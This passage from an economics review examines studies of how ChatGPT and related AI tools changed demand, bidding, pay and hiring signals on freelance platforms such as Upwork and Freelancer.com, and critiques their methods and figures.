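The number of job posts fell faster than the number of freelancers competing for them. In the affected markets Liu and colleagues studied, posts fell by 20% but bids by only 15%, and the average job drew 15% more bids. A separate analysis of the timing shows that posts dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out and kept falling, while bids declined gradually. Demirci and colleagues found 9% more bids per post, and Teutloff and colleagues found 22% more applicants per post in substitutable work, with no clear change in the total number of applications. If the number of applicants for a job rises from 30 to 37, the average applicant's chance of getting it falls from 3.3% to 2.7%, and there are also fewer such jobs to apply for.

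Clients' budgets changed less, and the studies disagree about the direction. Demirci and colleagues found that the maximum budget rose by about 6% in the affected groups, among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT. Teutloff and colleagues estimated a fall of about 12%, but it is just short of statistical significance and they treat it as no change. A client's average budget can rise even if she doesn't offer more for the same work, for example if she stops posting $30 articles and continues to post $300 reports.

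In their article, Demirci and colleagues also conclude that the remaining jobs were more complex. In the working paper, this conclusion rests on a 0.5% rise in the number of skill tags per post, which is one extra tag for every 40 posts if each post has five tags. Tags are too crude a measure to show that clients kept the harder work for freelancers, though they may well have done so.

### Coding and the move into programming

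The early studies don't agree on coding. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes language work as more exposed to substitution by AI, and technical work as benefiting because AI complements it. The post counts support the claim about language work better than the claim about technical work. In Liu and colleagues' data, posts for programming fell about as much as posts for other exposed work, and posts in Demirci and colleagues' software group fell by 21%. Teutloff and colleagues found no overall change in demand for complementary work. Within that category, demand for machine learning grew by 24% or 29% (the paper gives both figures) and demand for AI chatbots nearly tripled, while web skills such as JavaScript, HTML and CSS did worst among the programming clusters.

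Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers grouped the work. If a category includes both small website fixes and chatbot development, and the fixes are far more numerous, a drop in demand for fixes will make the whole category fall even if demand for chatbot development rises. The studies also used different platforms, and the one Teutloff and colleagues studied was growing.

Freelancers moved into programming even though posts for it were falling. Liu and colleagues estimate that bids fell by 21% in exposed markets outside programming but by 8% within it. As a result, bids per job rose by 22% in programming and 9% in the other exposed markets. New arrivals don't explain the difference, because the number of newly registered bidders changed by about the same amount in both groups. It makes sense that programming attracted freelancers, since programming jobs on the site were worth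 $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs, and ChatGPT had made it possible for people with little training to produce working code.

Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid both before and after ChatGPT's release to see who moved toward programming. They measured programming's share of the work each person bid on, and compared freelancers who had relied on exposed work with those who hadn't. Exposure raised that share by 7 percentage points among people with a perfect five-star rating and by 1.4 points among those with lower ratings or none. The gap was wider by past income. Exposed freelancers who had already earned money on the site raised their programming share by 11 points, while those who had never earned anything lowered theirs slightly.

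ChatGPT therefore opened programming mainly to people who were already doing well. They may have been more capable, or clients may have been willing to give a small coding job to a designer with fifty good reviews but not to a stranger. Ratings and past income are consistent with both explanations. The figures are also only for bids, and a freelancer can bid on programming work without winning any.

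### Image generators

In the best-known estimate for image generators, Demirci and colleagues found that posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. The estimate covers the year from July 2022, including eight months when ChatGPT was available. For the four months before its release, the fall was about 13%.

There are good reasons to doubt that image generators reduced demand this much, this soon. DALL-E 2 did not open to everyone until late September 2022, when much of the shorter period had already passed. One of the four statistical models in the working paper by Demirci and colleagues shows no effect on 3D modelling. Liu and colleagues, probably using data from the same site, tested the image tools separately and found no significant effect.

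In Demirci and colleagues' data, image work kept pace with the comparison groups when measured by total posts. After the image generators appeared, graphic design's share of all posts rose from 22.2% to 24.3%, and 3D modelling's rose from 5.5% to 6.0%. The comparison groups' combined share rose by almost the same proportion, from 12.2% to 13.5%. The main model gives a country whose clients post a few design jobs a week as much weight as the United States, so a fall in many such countries can produce a large estimated decline without many jobs disappearing. Total posts clearly support the writing result, since writing's share fell from 10.0% to 7.9%.

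### How much new work AI created

Some clients now post jobs that exist only because of generative AI, though perhaps not enough to replace the jobs that disappeared. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) searched 1.83 million Freelancer.com posts from January 2022 to April 2024 for the names of AI systems and related skills. Of the 960,000 posts made after ChatGPT's release, 16,277 (1.7%) mentioned them. The average number of such posts rose from 15 to 29 a day.

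Job posts about ChatGPT had a median minimum budget 42% higher than other posts, and freelancers' bids were also higher, but the jobs drew more competition. When Zhu and colleagues sorted these posts by topic, 1,560 asked for someone to build ChatGPT into an app or website and 735 asked for someone to produce content with it. Freelancers bid almost four times as much money for the building jobs. The content jobs had the smallest budgets and drew a median of 45 bids each, compared with 23 for the building jobs. A copywriter who loses work to ChatGPT can apply for the content jobs immediately, but would need to learn programming to do the building jobs.

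In Zhu and colleagues' data, the number of AI-related posts per day rose by about 0.03 each day after ChatGPT's release, while the number of all other posts per day fell by about 1.18. AI work therefore replaced roughly one in 40 lost posts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the new jobs created new kinds of demand and "not only compensated for this decline" in other posts, but the increase was too small to compensate for it.

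Their causal estimate has a related problem. They used difference-in-differences to compare AI-related posts with all others, and concluded that ChatGPT added about 750 AI-related posts a day, although there were only 29 a day in total. The real increase was about 14 a day. Nearly all of the rest of the estimate comes from the fall in other posts, which the method counts as a gain for AI work. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT had no effect on other posts, but most other researchers were trying to measure that effect.

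The data are more useful as a simple count of posts, which fell 28%, from about 2,600 a day before ChatGPT to 1,900 after. There is no comparison group to show how much of the fall was due to AI, and early 2022 may have been unusually busy. The company's figure of 1.1 million posts for the 2024 fiscal year is about 3,000 a day, so either the data set misses many posts or the company counts them differently.

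### Job posts in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from market analysts and the platforms themselves, and none of them has a comparison group. The Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express, in *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*, reports an analysis of 2.2 million Upwork posts without naming the analyst. Total posts fell by about 9% in 2025, and 11 of the 12 categories shrank:

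| Category | Change in Upwork posts, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Writing | −32% |
| IT and networking | −27% |
| Translation | −20% |
| Web and mobile development | −13% |
| Engineering | −5% |
| Design and creative | +0.5% |

Three years after ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing were still falling much faster than the overall market, so the early losses were not a one-time drop. Entry-level jobs shrank from 15% of posts to less than 9%, according to a newspaper report that doesn't give the time period.

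The decline continued in 2026. Ovcharenko (2026), in *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, counted 448,118 public job posts between April and June, 14% fewer than in the previous quarter and 27% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. All 12 categories shrank. Ovcharenko has a commercial interest in how people read the market because he runs GigRadar, which sells bidding software to freelance agencies. But reporting a decline is unlikely to help him sell that software, and he uses the figures to retract his March claim that the market wasn't shrinking.

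Large jobs and expert jobs were now falling faster than small and entry-level ones, whereas in 2023 short jobs had taken almost all the losses. Fixed-price jobs worth over $5,000 dropped by 19% in a single quarter, against 12% for jobs under $100. Posts asking for experts fell by 19% and entry-level posts by 11%. This could be because AI now saves clients time on large projects, as the example of the online shop suggests, but it could also reflect a cut in company budgets, since firms tend to postpone large projects first.

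The number of posts for jobs under $500 fell by 13%, but their median posted budget stayed at about $75. Posted budgets don't show what freelancers actually received, because contracts can be worth more or less.

Ovcharenko also found that posts for work that requires being present or speaking live fell by 2%, while posts for work delivered as a file fell by 20%. Presentation design fell by 39% and infographics by 37%, so the 2025 growth in design posts did not last for all designers. The gap between live work and files makes sense if AI is the cause, but he seems to have grouped the skills after seeing which had grown and which had shrunk, which makes some gap almost certain.

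Posts from French clients fell by 31% and those from British clients by 18%, while those from Indian clients fell by 4% and those from Pakistani clients rose by 6%. Ovcharenko attributes this mainly to tariffs, energy prices and interest rates. But companies in rich countries have also adopted AI faster, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

A quarterly fall of 14% may partly reflect the season. Upwork reported that demand for e-commerce development fell 56% from November to December, and attributed such drops to the time of year. Some clients may also have stopped posting jobs publicly without hiring less. In April 2026, Upwork launched a tool that lets clients search for freelancers inside ChatGPT, and hires that begin with a client contacting a freelancer directly may never appear in a count of public posts.

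The platforms describe the market more optimistically. Upwork (2025) titled its first monthly hiring report "AI Amplifies Demand for Human Skills". The report covers posts in the United States and focuses on particular skills. Demand for some skills can grow while the overall market shrinks, so such growth is weak evidence about the average freelancer's prospects.

### Do the early coding results still hold?

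Clients have continued to post fewer coding jobs as AI has become much better at coding, so on the numbers alone, the early finding that demand for coding fell still holds. On Upwork, posts for web and mobile development fell by 13% in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, they fell by about 24,500, a third of all the posts lost.

It is less clear that coding has suffered more than other work. Coding fell by 13% in 2025, only slightly more than the market's 9%, while writing fell by 32%. Coding accounted for a third of the lost posts, but that may be close to its normal share, since software made up about a third of posts in Demirci and colleagues' data from 2021 to 2023. However, if AI is now reducing demand for most digital work, comparing coding with the market will understate AI's effect on coding. The studies that compared different kinds of work directly end in 2023, when ChatGPT could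 write a short script but could not reliably build and test a whole application.

The growth in specialist AI work seen in the 2023 figures is also in doubt. Freelancer's *Humans Strike Back* (2025), based on more than 251,000 posts from the second quarter of 2025, reported that demand for machine learning and backend development fell, while communications jobs rose 25%. The Financial Express reports that Upwork posts for the programming languages Python, Julia and Rust grew by over 50%. Python is the usual language for machine learning, so demand for machine learning may have been rising on Upwork while it fell on Freelancer.

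## What contract records show about freelancers' jobs, pay and prices

In the first five months after ChatGPT's release, freelance writers on Upwork started about 14% fewer jobs than they would have if their work had kept pace with other occupations. This drop is smaller than the early fall in job posts, but much larger than the 2% usually quoted from the same study. There are also signs in contract records that clients are moving towards cheaper freelancers, but this evidence is weaker, and none of the researchers tested whether lower-income countries gained from the shift.

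### Why a 2% fall can mean one job in seven

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 79,000 freelancers from Upwork profiles in April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly jobs of freelancers in writing, proofreading and copyediting fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations.

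These percentages are hard to compare with the fall in job posts because freelancers in this sample started a new job in only 18% of months. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a similar function that is defined at zero. Changes on this scale match percentage changes when the numbers are large, but not when they are mostly zeros and ones.

Suppose 18 out of 100 writers get one job each in a month and the other 82 get none. If two of the 18 lose their job, the number of jobs falls by 11%, from 18 to 16. On the transformed scale, one job counts as 0.88 and no job as 0. The average across the 100 writers therefore falls by 2 × 0.88 ÷ 100, or about 0.018, which looks like a fall of 2%.

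In an appendix, Hui and colleagues also used two statistical models designed for counts, which directly estimate the proportional change in the number of jobs. Both estimate a fall of about 14% for writers. The margin of error in one runs from about 4% to 24%.

The 5.2% fall in earnings has a similar problem, because its size depends on the unit of money. If Hui and colleagues had recorded earnings in cents instead of dollars, the same data would have produced a fall roughly twice as large. Other versions of their analysis gave estimates from 3.5% to 9.5%. Writers on the platform very probably earned less, but the study's estimate of how much less is unreliable.

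Even a 14% fall in jobs is only about half the 30% fall in writing posts that Demirci and colleagues estimated. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Hui and colleagues' data end after five months, when the losses were still growing. Clients may also have first stopped posting the kinds of jobs that rarely led to a hire. And about half the contracts in the Upwork data came from private posts, which a count of public posts would miss. A writer with regular clients could stay busy for months while public demand fell.

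The comparison group also adds uncertainty because it seems to include both translators, who lost work after ChatGPT's release according to Qiao and colleagues, and web developers, who gained it. Including translators would make the writers' losses look too small, while including web developers would make them look too large.

### Designers and illustrators

Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for about 81,000 freelancers, this time comparing design, image editing and art with unaffected work. The main results are almost identical to those for writing, but the count models give a different picture:

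| | Writing, after ChatGPT | Image work, after April 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly jobs, main estimate | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Monthly earnings, main estimate | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Chance of starting a job in a given month | −1.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Number of jobs, first count model | −14% | −5% (not significant) |
| Number of jobs, second count model | −14% | −3% |

The timing also raises doubt, because Hui and colleagues start the "after" period in April 2022, months before most clients could use DALL-E 2 or Midjourney. Without the control variables, the fall in earnings shrinks to 2.2% and is no longer statistically significant. Like the job posts, these contracts are weak evidence that early image generators took much work from designers.

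### Did the best freelancers lose most?

Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong record protected freelancers, and some signs that those with the strongest records lost the most. According to *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS, every 1% increase in a freelancer's past earnings led to an additional 0.5% drop in job opportunities and a 1.7% drop in monthly income.

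Those figures can't be right, because they imply that a writer who had earned 60% more than a colleague would have lost an extra 102% of her income. The paper's text contains the same mistake, but its tables show that past earnings are on a logarithmic scale. The extra losses of 0.5% of jobs and 1.7% of income are therefore for someone who had earned about 2.7 times as much. A writer who had earned ten times as much as a colleague would have lost about 1.2% more jobs and 3.9% more income, and the income estimate is only marginally significant.

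Other measures of quality mostly show the same pattern. Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge or higher hourly rates had larger losses than other writers, but the number of past jobs made no clear difference. The gap is largest in image work. In the first version of the paper, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) found that designers and artists in the upper half by past earnings lost an extra 7% of jobs and 14% of income.

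However, successful freelancers have more work to lose. Suppose ChatGPT reduced every writer's work by a tenth. A writer with a 50% chance of a new job each month would drop to 45%, a loss of five percentage points, while one with a 5% chance would drop to 4.5%, a loss of half a point. Because the data contain so many zeros, the main estimates roughly measure the loss in percentage points, so they would show a larger loss for the first writer even though both lost the same share. The results therefore show that freelancers with strong records also lost work, but not that they lost a larger share of it than others did.

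Teutloff and colleagues' job posts suggest that demand for experts depends on the type of work. One of the researchers, Maria del Rio-Chanona, explains in the Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* that this demand is shrinking in skills that AI can replace and rising in skills that it complements. Demand would then fall for expert translators and rise for experts in machine learning. Freelancers at the very top may fare differently again, since Betai and Chen found that the share of the top 1% rose on the platform they studied.

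### Hours and hourly rates

Freelancers can lose income through fewer jobs, fewer hours or lower rates, and the contract studies mainly show fewer jobs. Among writers who found work in a given month, earnings were about 5% lower, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Hui and colleagues also divided earnings by jobs to get a rough price per job, and found no significant drop among the better freelancers.

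New work involving AI doesn't seem to pay much more per hour either. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI analysis of Upwork data, compares AI-related jobs with other jobs in the same kind of work and the same month. Clients offered similar hourly rates for both, but bought about 41% more hours on AI-related contracts in the first 90 days after hiring.

Clients can pay less even when individual freelancers' rates stay the same. If a client replaces a $40 translator with a $15 one, neither translator has changed their rate, but the client pays less than half as much for translation.

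### Are clients paying less for skill?

Before generative AI, clients saw large differences between freelancers. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in an index of workers' characteristics affected demand as much as a 38% difference in wages. Clients also considered only 18 workers on average before hiring, which limited direct competition between similar workers.

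Technology can erode this advantage. In *The Commoditization of Labor* (2026), Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson argue that when firms standardise tasks, output depends less on who does the work. Workers become more productive but easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining power and can lower their wages.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this effect on Upwork. From 201,857 profiles visible in March 2026, they selected 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a kind of work. These people account for 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. The analysis has four steps:

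1. Siddiq and Zhang converted the text of profiles and past reviews into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. This let them use the whole text without deciding in advance which details mattered.
2. For each quarter, they fitted a formula that predicts how many contracts each freelancer won. It uses self-presentation (such as title, description, skills and country), credentials (education, past employment and portfolio), reputation (reviews, ratings and badges) and the posted hourly rate.
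3. They divided each prediction among these four types of information.
4. They compared how the four contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed kinds of work.

The third step uses Shapley values, which divide a total fairly among the things that produced it together. Suppose the average freelancer wins 2.0 contracts a quarter and the formula uses only reputation and price. For one translator, it predicts 3.0 contracts from her reputation alone, 2.4 from her price alone and 3.2 from both. Reputation adds 1.0 if it is counted first and 0.8 if it is counted second, so its contribution is the average, 0.9. Price adds 0.4 or 0.2, so its contribution is 0.3. The two contributions add up to 1.2, the difference between her predicted 3.2 contracts and the average of 2.0. With four types of information, Siddiq and Zhang had to fit 16 versions of the formula for each quarter,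 one for each possible combination, including none.

The results compare the most exposed work, which is translation, with work that has no exposure, such as audio production:

| | All quarters since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three skill signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand gap between freelancers with strong and weak skill signals | −6.2% | −10.3% |
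| Demand gap between higher- and lower-priced freelancers | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

All the effects are larger in the final year, so the change did not end with the first wave of ChatGPT use. As in Hui and colleagues' study, the percentages probably understate the loss of contracts because more than half of the quarterly counts are zero.

Siddiq and Zhang interpret the second and third rows as evidence that clients gave less weight to skill and more to price. AI-written applications may have made freelancers' self-descriptions less informative, but that wouldn't explain why credentials and reputation also contributed less.

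Lower demand could explain the fall in the skill signals more simply. Siddiq and Zhang fitted one formula per quarter for all kinds of work, and a translator's description, past jobs and reviews all show that she is a translator. If clients buy less translation, the formula will predict fewer contracts for people with such profiles, and all three contributions will fall, even if clients still choose the best translator they can find. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total has to fall roughly in line with demand. They put more emphasis on price, whose contribution rose despite that trend. But this could also happen if translators charge less than average and low prices started to attract more work across the whole platform.

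The last row of the table is a more direct test, because commoditisation should move work from expensive freelancers to cheap ones. Work clearly moved this way only in the final year. Siddiq and Zhang checked this result by randomly shuffling the exposure scores among 102 kinds of work 2,000 times. For the price gap, 41% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the real one over the whole period, and 12% did for the final year. Few shuffles reproduced both gaps (4.4% for the whole period and 0.5% for the final year), but any two results are rarer together than separately, so these figures make the evidence look stronger than it is.

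The exposure scores are also out of date. They measure the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could halve the time for. Translation scores 0.8, software development 0.05 and graphic design zero, so the scores barely reflect image generators and coding agents. If AI has also reduced demand for designers and programmers, the comparison with them understates what translators and writers have lost.

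The evidence makes commoditisation on Upwork plausible, especially since 2025, but doesn't rule out a simple fall in demand for translation and writing.

### Missing freelancers and old prices

Closed accounts are a problem here too, because Siddiq and Zhang's data leave out anyone who left before March 2026. If translators left more often than audio producers, the estimated fall in demand is too small. The estimated shift towards cheaper translators could be too small if expensive translators left for salaried jobs, or too large if cheap translators with few orders left, since those who remain would be unusually successful. The problem is smaller for Hui and colleagues, who collected their profiles only five months after ChatGPT's release.

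Siddiq and Zhang's sample also excludes newcomers, because everyone in it had a contract in 2022. When a client replaces an established translator with someone who joined in 2024, the data include the work the translator lost but not the work the newcomer gained. The study is therefore better evidence about established freelancers than about the total amount of work.

Siddiq and Zhang also saw each profile only once, so they used the hourly rate from March 2026 for all five years. A translator who cut her rate from $40 to $20 in 2024 would count as a $20 translator from the start, and the data would not show her pay cut. They justify this by showing that the 2026 rates correlate strongly (0.85) with what freelancers earned per hour before ChatGPT. One freelancer's hourly pay typically varied by about $8 over time, while posted rates varied by about $46 between freelancers. Pay is therefore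 stable enough for the 2026 rates to separate cheap freelancers from expensive ones. But $8 is a large change for someone who charges $20, so the study can't show whether individual freelancers had to accept less.

### What freelancers bid for

Freelancers also changed which jobs they applied for. In *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) compared bids on Upwork around ChatGPT's release with data from the previous year. They measured specialisation by squaring the share of a freelancer's bids in each kind of work and adding the squares. Someone who splits her bids evenly between blog writing and translation scores 0.5, and someone who bids only on blog writing scores 1.

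After ChatGPT's release, freelancers concentrated their bids on fewer kinds of work, and more of them changed their main speciality. A writer might have stopped bidding on translation and blogs to focus on grant applications, for example. Experienced and highly skilled freelancers changed less and were more likely to stay in their field and adopt AI there, perhaps because they had invested more in that field. Yiu and colleagues also report that repositioning can offset some of the damage to a freelancer's results on the platform.

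Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, published figures from a draft of the study, which covered 312,143 freelancers. Those who were active before ChatGPT submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids afterwards, while total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady. This drop is much larger than the 15% fall in bids that Liu and colleagues found in exposed markets, but their figure also included newcomers. A comparison with the previous year also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes, such as any slowdown in remote work after the pandemic.

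In the draft, established freelancers in software and data work faced many new competitors and shifted their bids away from jobs worth over $1,000. In the published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, freelancers more exposed to AI shifted towards higher-value contracts. These results can both be true despite seeming to disagree, because the first is about fields where competition grew and the second is about people whose work AI could do. For example, a programmer with more rivals might start bidding on small fixes while a writer gives up $30 articles and tries for $2,000 reports. The two versions agree about highly skilled freelancers, who moved to smaller jobs more often in the draft and to larger jobs less often in the published paper. Neither version's results show which of these bids succeeded.

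### What cheaper hiring would mean for lower-income countries

If clients are moving towards cheaper freelancers, some of that work should go to lower-income countries, where online pay tends to be lower. But more work doesn't necessarily raise freelancers' total income there. Suppose a translator in Lahore with ten years of good reviews sells 80 hours a month at $25 an hour, and a newcomer there sells 20 hours at $10. Together they earn $2,200 a month. Then clients stop paying extra for experience and send more work to Pakistan, and both translators sell 80 hours at $12. Their combined hours rise from 100 to 160, but their combined income falls to $1,920. The newcomer's income rises from $200 to $960, while the experienced translator's falls from $2,000 to $960.

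Siddiq and Zhang point out that freelancers would also have less reason to invest in certificates, portfolios and ratings. For freelancers in lower-income countries, these may be the main way to charge foreign clients more than the cheapest competitors.

None of these papers tests whether this is happening. Siddiq and Zhang know each freelancer's country but use it only as an input to their formula. Only 16% of the freelancers in Hui and colleagues' writing sample were in the United States, but the rest include people in other rich countries, and there are no separate estimates by country.

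The estimates by hourly rate come closest to comparing richer and poorer countries. The fall in jobs was about 1.4 percentage points larger for a writer charging $40 an hour than for one charging $10, compared with an average fall of 2%. If rates depended only on location, this would suggest a smaller fall in lower-income countries, but a writer charging $10 could be a beginner in Ohio or an expert in Dhaka. Freelancers with higher rates also tended to have more work to lose.

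Knowledge at Wharton reports that bidding on software and data jobs grew most among international freelancers, who may have used AI to get around language barriers or a lack of formal training. If so, AI has brought more people from abroad into the competition, but the report doesn't give the number who were hired. A direct test would compare freelancers who do the same work at similar prices in different countries, before and after ChatGPT. Siddiq and Zhang appear to have the data for this test.

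## How AI-written applications changed who gets hired

Before ChatGPT, a freelancer with no reviews could stand out by writing a cover letter that showed he had read the client's post. With AI, writing such letters took almost no effort, and clients on Freelancer.com soon gave them less weight. It is less clear how much this changed who got the work, because the best-known figures come from a simulation.

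### The cover letter as a signal

When the shop owner in Ohio posts a job to fix her broken order form, most applicants reply that they are expert web developers. One writes that the form probably stopped working when she changed payment providers, and asks which one she uses now. An experienced programmer can write that in two minutes, but someone who has never repaired a form might need half an hour and wouldn't bother for a small chance at $100. So even though the owner can't judge code, she can infer that this applicant probably knows the work.

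Economists call such a letter a signal, meaning an action that lets others infer a hidden quality because people who have that quality can do it more easily. If ChatGPT can write the same letter for anyone in ten seconds, every applicant can send one and the owner learns nothing from it.

Good writing can also help by making a freelancer's real skills easier to see. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) call this the "clarity view" in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* and contrast it with the signalling view. AI should help clients choose well if clarity matters more, but make their choices worse if the signal matters more.

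### What clients paid for a tailored letter

In their sample of small coding jobs, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare each letter with the job post and score it on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant understood the goal or proposed a plan. The other four were relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. Galdin and Silbert counted tailoring double, and set the tailoring score to zero if the letter was more than 96% identical to another from the same applicant. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small set of letters, the model disagreed with a human reader no more than two human readers disagreed with each other.

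Before ChatGPT, one client wanted a Shopify store where customers could design their own blankets. One applicant spent 33 seconds on the job listing, listed his programming languages and scored 6.0. Another spent just over two minutes, mentioned the colours, text and photo uploads, and suggested two ways to build them. He scored 14.8, despite clumsy English. In 2024, an applicant for a car finance website job used the platform's AI tool and also scored 14.8, in 31 seconds.

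| Observed on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to clients of a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point | +1.7 points | None |

An applicant with the better letter was as likely to win as an otherwise identical one who bid $26 less. The average bid was about $149. This advantage started to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and shrank further when the platform launched its own writing tool in April 2023. It had not disappeared by July 2024, when the data end, but letter-writing tools have improved since then.

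Clients had paid mainly for tailoring. When Galdin and Silbert tested tailoring and general quality separately, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was worth about $27, and the same increase in general quality was worth about $7. They describe the value of general quality as indistinguishable from zero, but their estimates show a small, statistically significant effect. Polished English alone therefore probably did little to help an applicant.

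Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Time spent predicted five-star work almost as strongly in 2024. But clients can't see how long an applicant spent, and they could no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring.

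### Simulating a market without the signal

These records can't show whether clients ended up with less able freelancers, because nobody observes ability directly. Galdin and Silbert therefore fitted a model to the data from before ChatGPT and used it to simulate what would happen if letters became worthless:

1. They estimated how much a lower bid or a better letter raised an applicant's chance of winning.
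2. They inferred ability from effort. Suppose an extra minute raises someone's chance of winning from 2% to 3%, on a job that would earn her $50 after her costs. That minute is worth 50 cents to her. If she spends it, the effort must cost her less than that, and the model treats people with lower costs of effort as more able. It uses bids in a similar way to infer the lowest price each person would accept.
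3. They estimated what clients would pay for ability, which came to $52 for one standard deviation.
4. They removed the letters. Clients then chose by price, reputation, country and how soon each person applied, and applicants adjusted their bids.

In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able people tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when price counted for more. Reputation, country and application time explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so clients could not use them to identify the more able applicants. The average winning bid fell by 5%, which made up for the weaker hires and left clients about as well off as before. Freelancers as a group lost about 4% of their gains from the market.

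The 19% figure comes from a simulation, not from a measurement of what happened after ChatGPT. The simulation removes the signal from application letters entirely, although the signal kept more than half of its value to clients in 2024. It also assumes that AI changed nothing else. "Ability" has a narrow meaning here, so an excellent programmer who dislikes writing letters would count as less able. The ability estimates do predict five-star completions, which gives the method some support.

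Prices fell after ChatGPT's release, as the simulation predicted, with the average winning bid in the sample dropping from $113 to $108. But bids in general fell by a similar percentage, and both AI-assisted coding and the doubling of applications could have lowered them even if the value of letters had not changed.

### When the platform wrote the letters

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched its AI Bid Writer without advance notice. The tool drafted a cover letter from the job post in one click. Only freelancers on plans costing at least $8.95 a month could use it, and clients couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.5 million cover letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. After the launch, 62% of eligible freelancers tried the tool, and 17% of all letters came from it.

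Cui and colleagues measured how closely a letter was tailored to a job post by counting the words the two had in common, giving rarer words more weight. Sharing "blanket", for example, counts more than sharing "website". Unlike Galdin and Silbert's score, this one also rises when an applicant simply copies the client's wording.

The researchers compared freelancers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Access raised the chance that a client would message an applicant by 0.43 percentage points, from a base of 7%. Since most people with access still wrote most of their letters without the tool, the estimated effect of using it is much larger, at 3.6 points, or about half the original rate. Both estimates are only weakly significant, and the gain faded after two months, perhaps because clients learned to recognise the letters. The estimated effect of access doubles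 without an adjustment for the release of GPT-4, which came out five weeks before the tool.

Applicants with the tool probably made some of their gain at the expense of those without it, which widens the gap between the two groups. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the tool helped applicants win jobs.

The evidence that tailoring became a weaker signal is stronger. After the launch, tailoring's link to callbacks weakened by 51% and its link to job offers by 79%. This fits Galdin and Silbert's results despite the cruder measure, though both teams used data from the same platform. Clients also relied slightly more on the platform's ranking of applicants by past reviews when choosing whom to message, but not whom to hire. By contrast, Siddiq and Zhang, who studied Upwork over a longer period, found that reputation contributed less to demand. The share of Freelancer.com posts that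 led to a hire stayed about the same, so any effect of the tool was on who got the jobs rather than on how many there were.

Applicants sent more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute. Among letters from the same person, an extra three and a half minutes of editing was associated with a chance of winning the job that was 0.3 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.6%. The editing may not be the cause, because people may spend more time on the jobs that suit them best.

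### AI help with profiles and job posts

An experiment from before ChatGPT supports the clarity view. In June and July 2021, a large platform gave a random half of 480,948 new freelancers spelling, grammar and style suggestions while they wrote their profiles. van Inwegen and colleagues found that the help raised the share who got a job in their first month from 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 8%. Clients rated the two groups' work equally. The extra hires were therefore probably not much worse than the others, but there were too few of them for a modest difference to show up in the average rating.

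This result is consistent with the findings on letters. A freelancer writes one profile for all clients, so correcting its spelling doesn't suggest that he has studied a particular job. Generative AI can correct the spelling in a letter and also give that impression.

A detailed job post suggests that a client is serious about hiring. In an experiment in June and July 2023, a platform offered some of 181,962 first-time clients an AI-written first draft of their post. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, report that the clients offered a draft were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but made no more hires. Their posts were more generic, and freelancers' losses from time wasted on them were six times the clients' savings. In an earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) estimated that the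 posts were 18% less likely to lead to a hire. If AI drafts have become common, counts of job posts may therefore understate how far real demand has fallen.

### Newcomers in lower-income countries

The profile experiment suggests that help with writing English doesn't close the hiring gap between newcomers from English-speaking countries and those from elsewhere. More than 80% of the freelancers in the experiment lived in countries where English is not the native language. The writing help improved their spelling more than it did for freelancers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. But their chance of getting a job rose from 2.6% to 2.9%, while the other group's rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. The proportional gains were similar, and the difference between them is too uncertain to say who benefited more.

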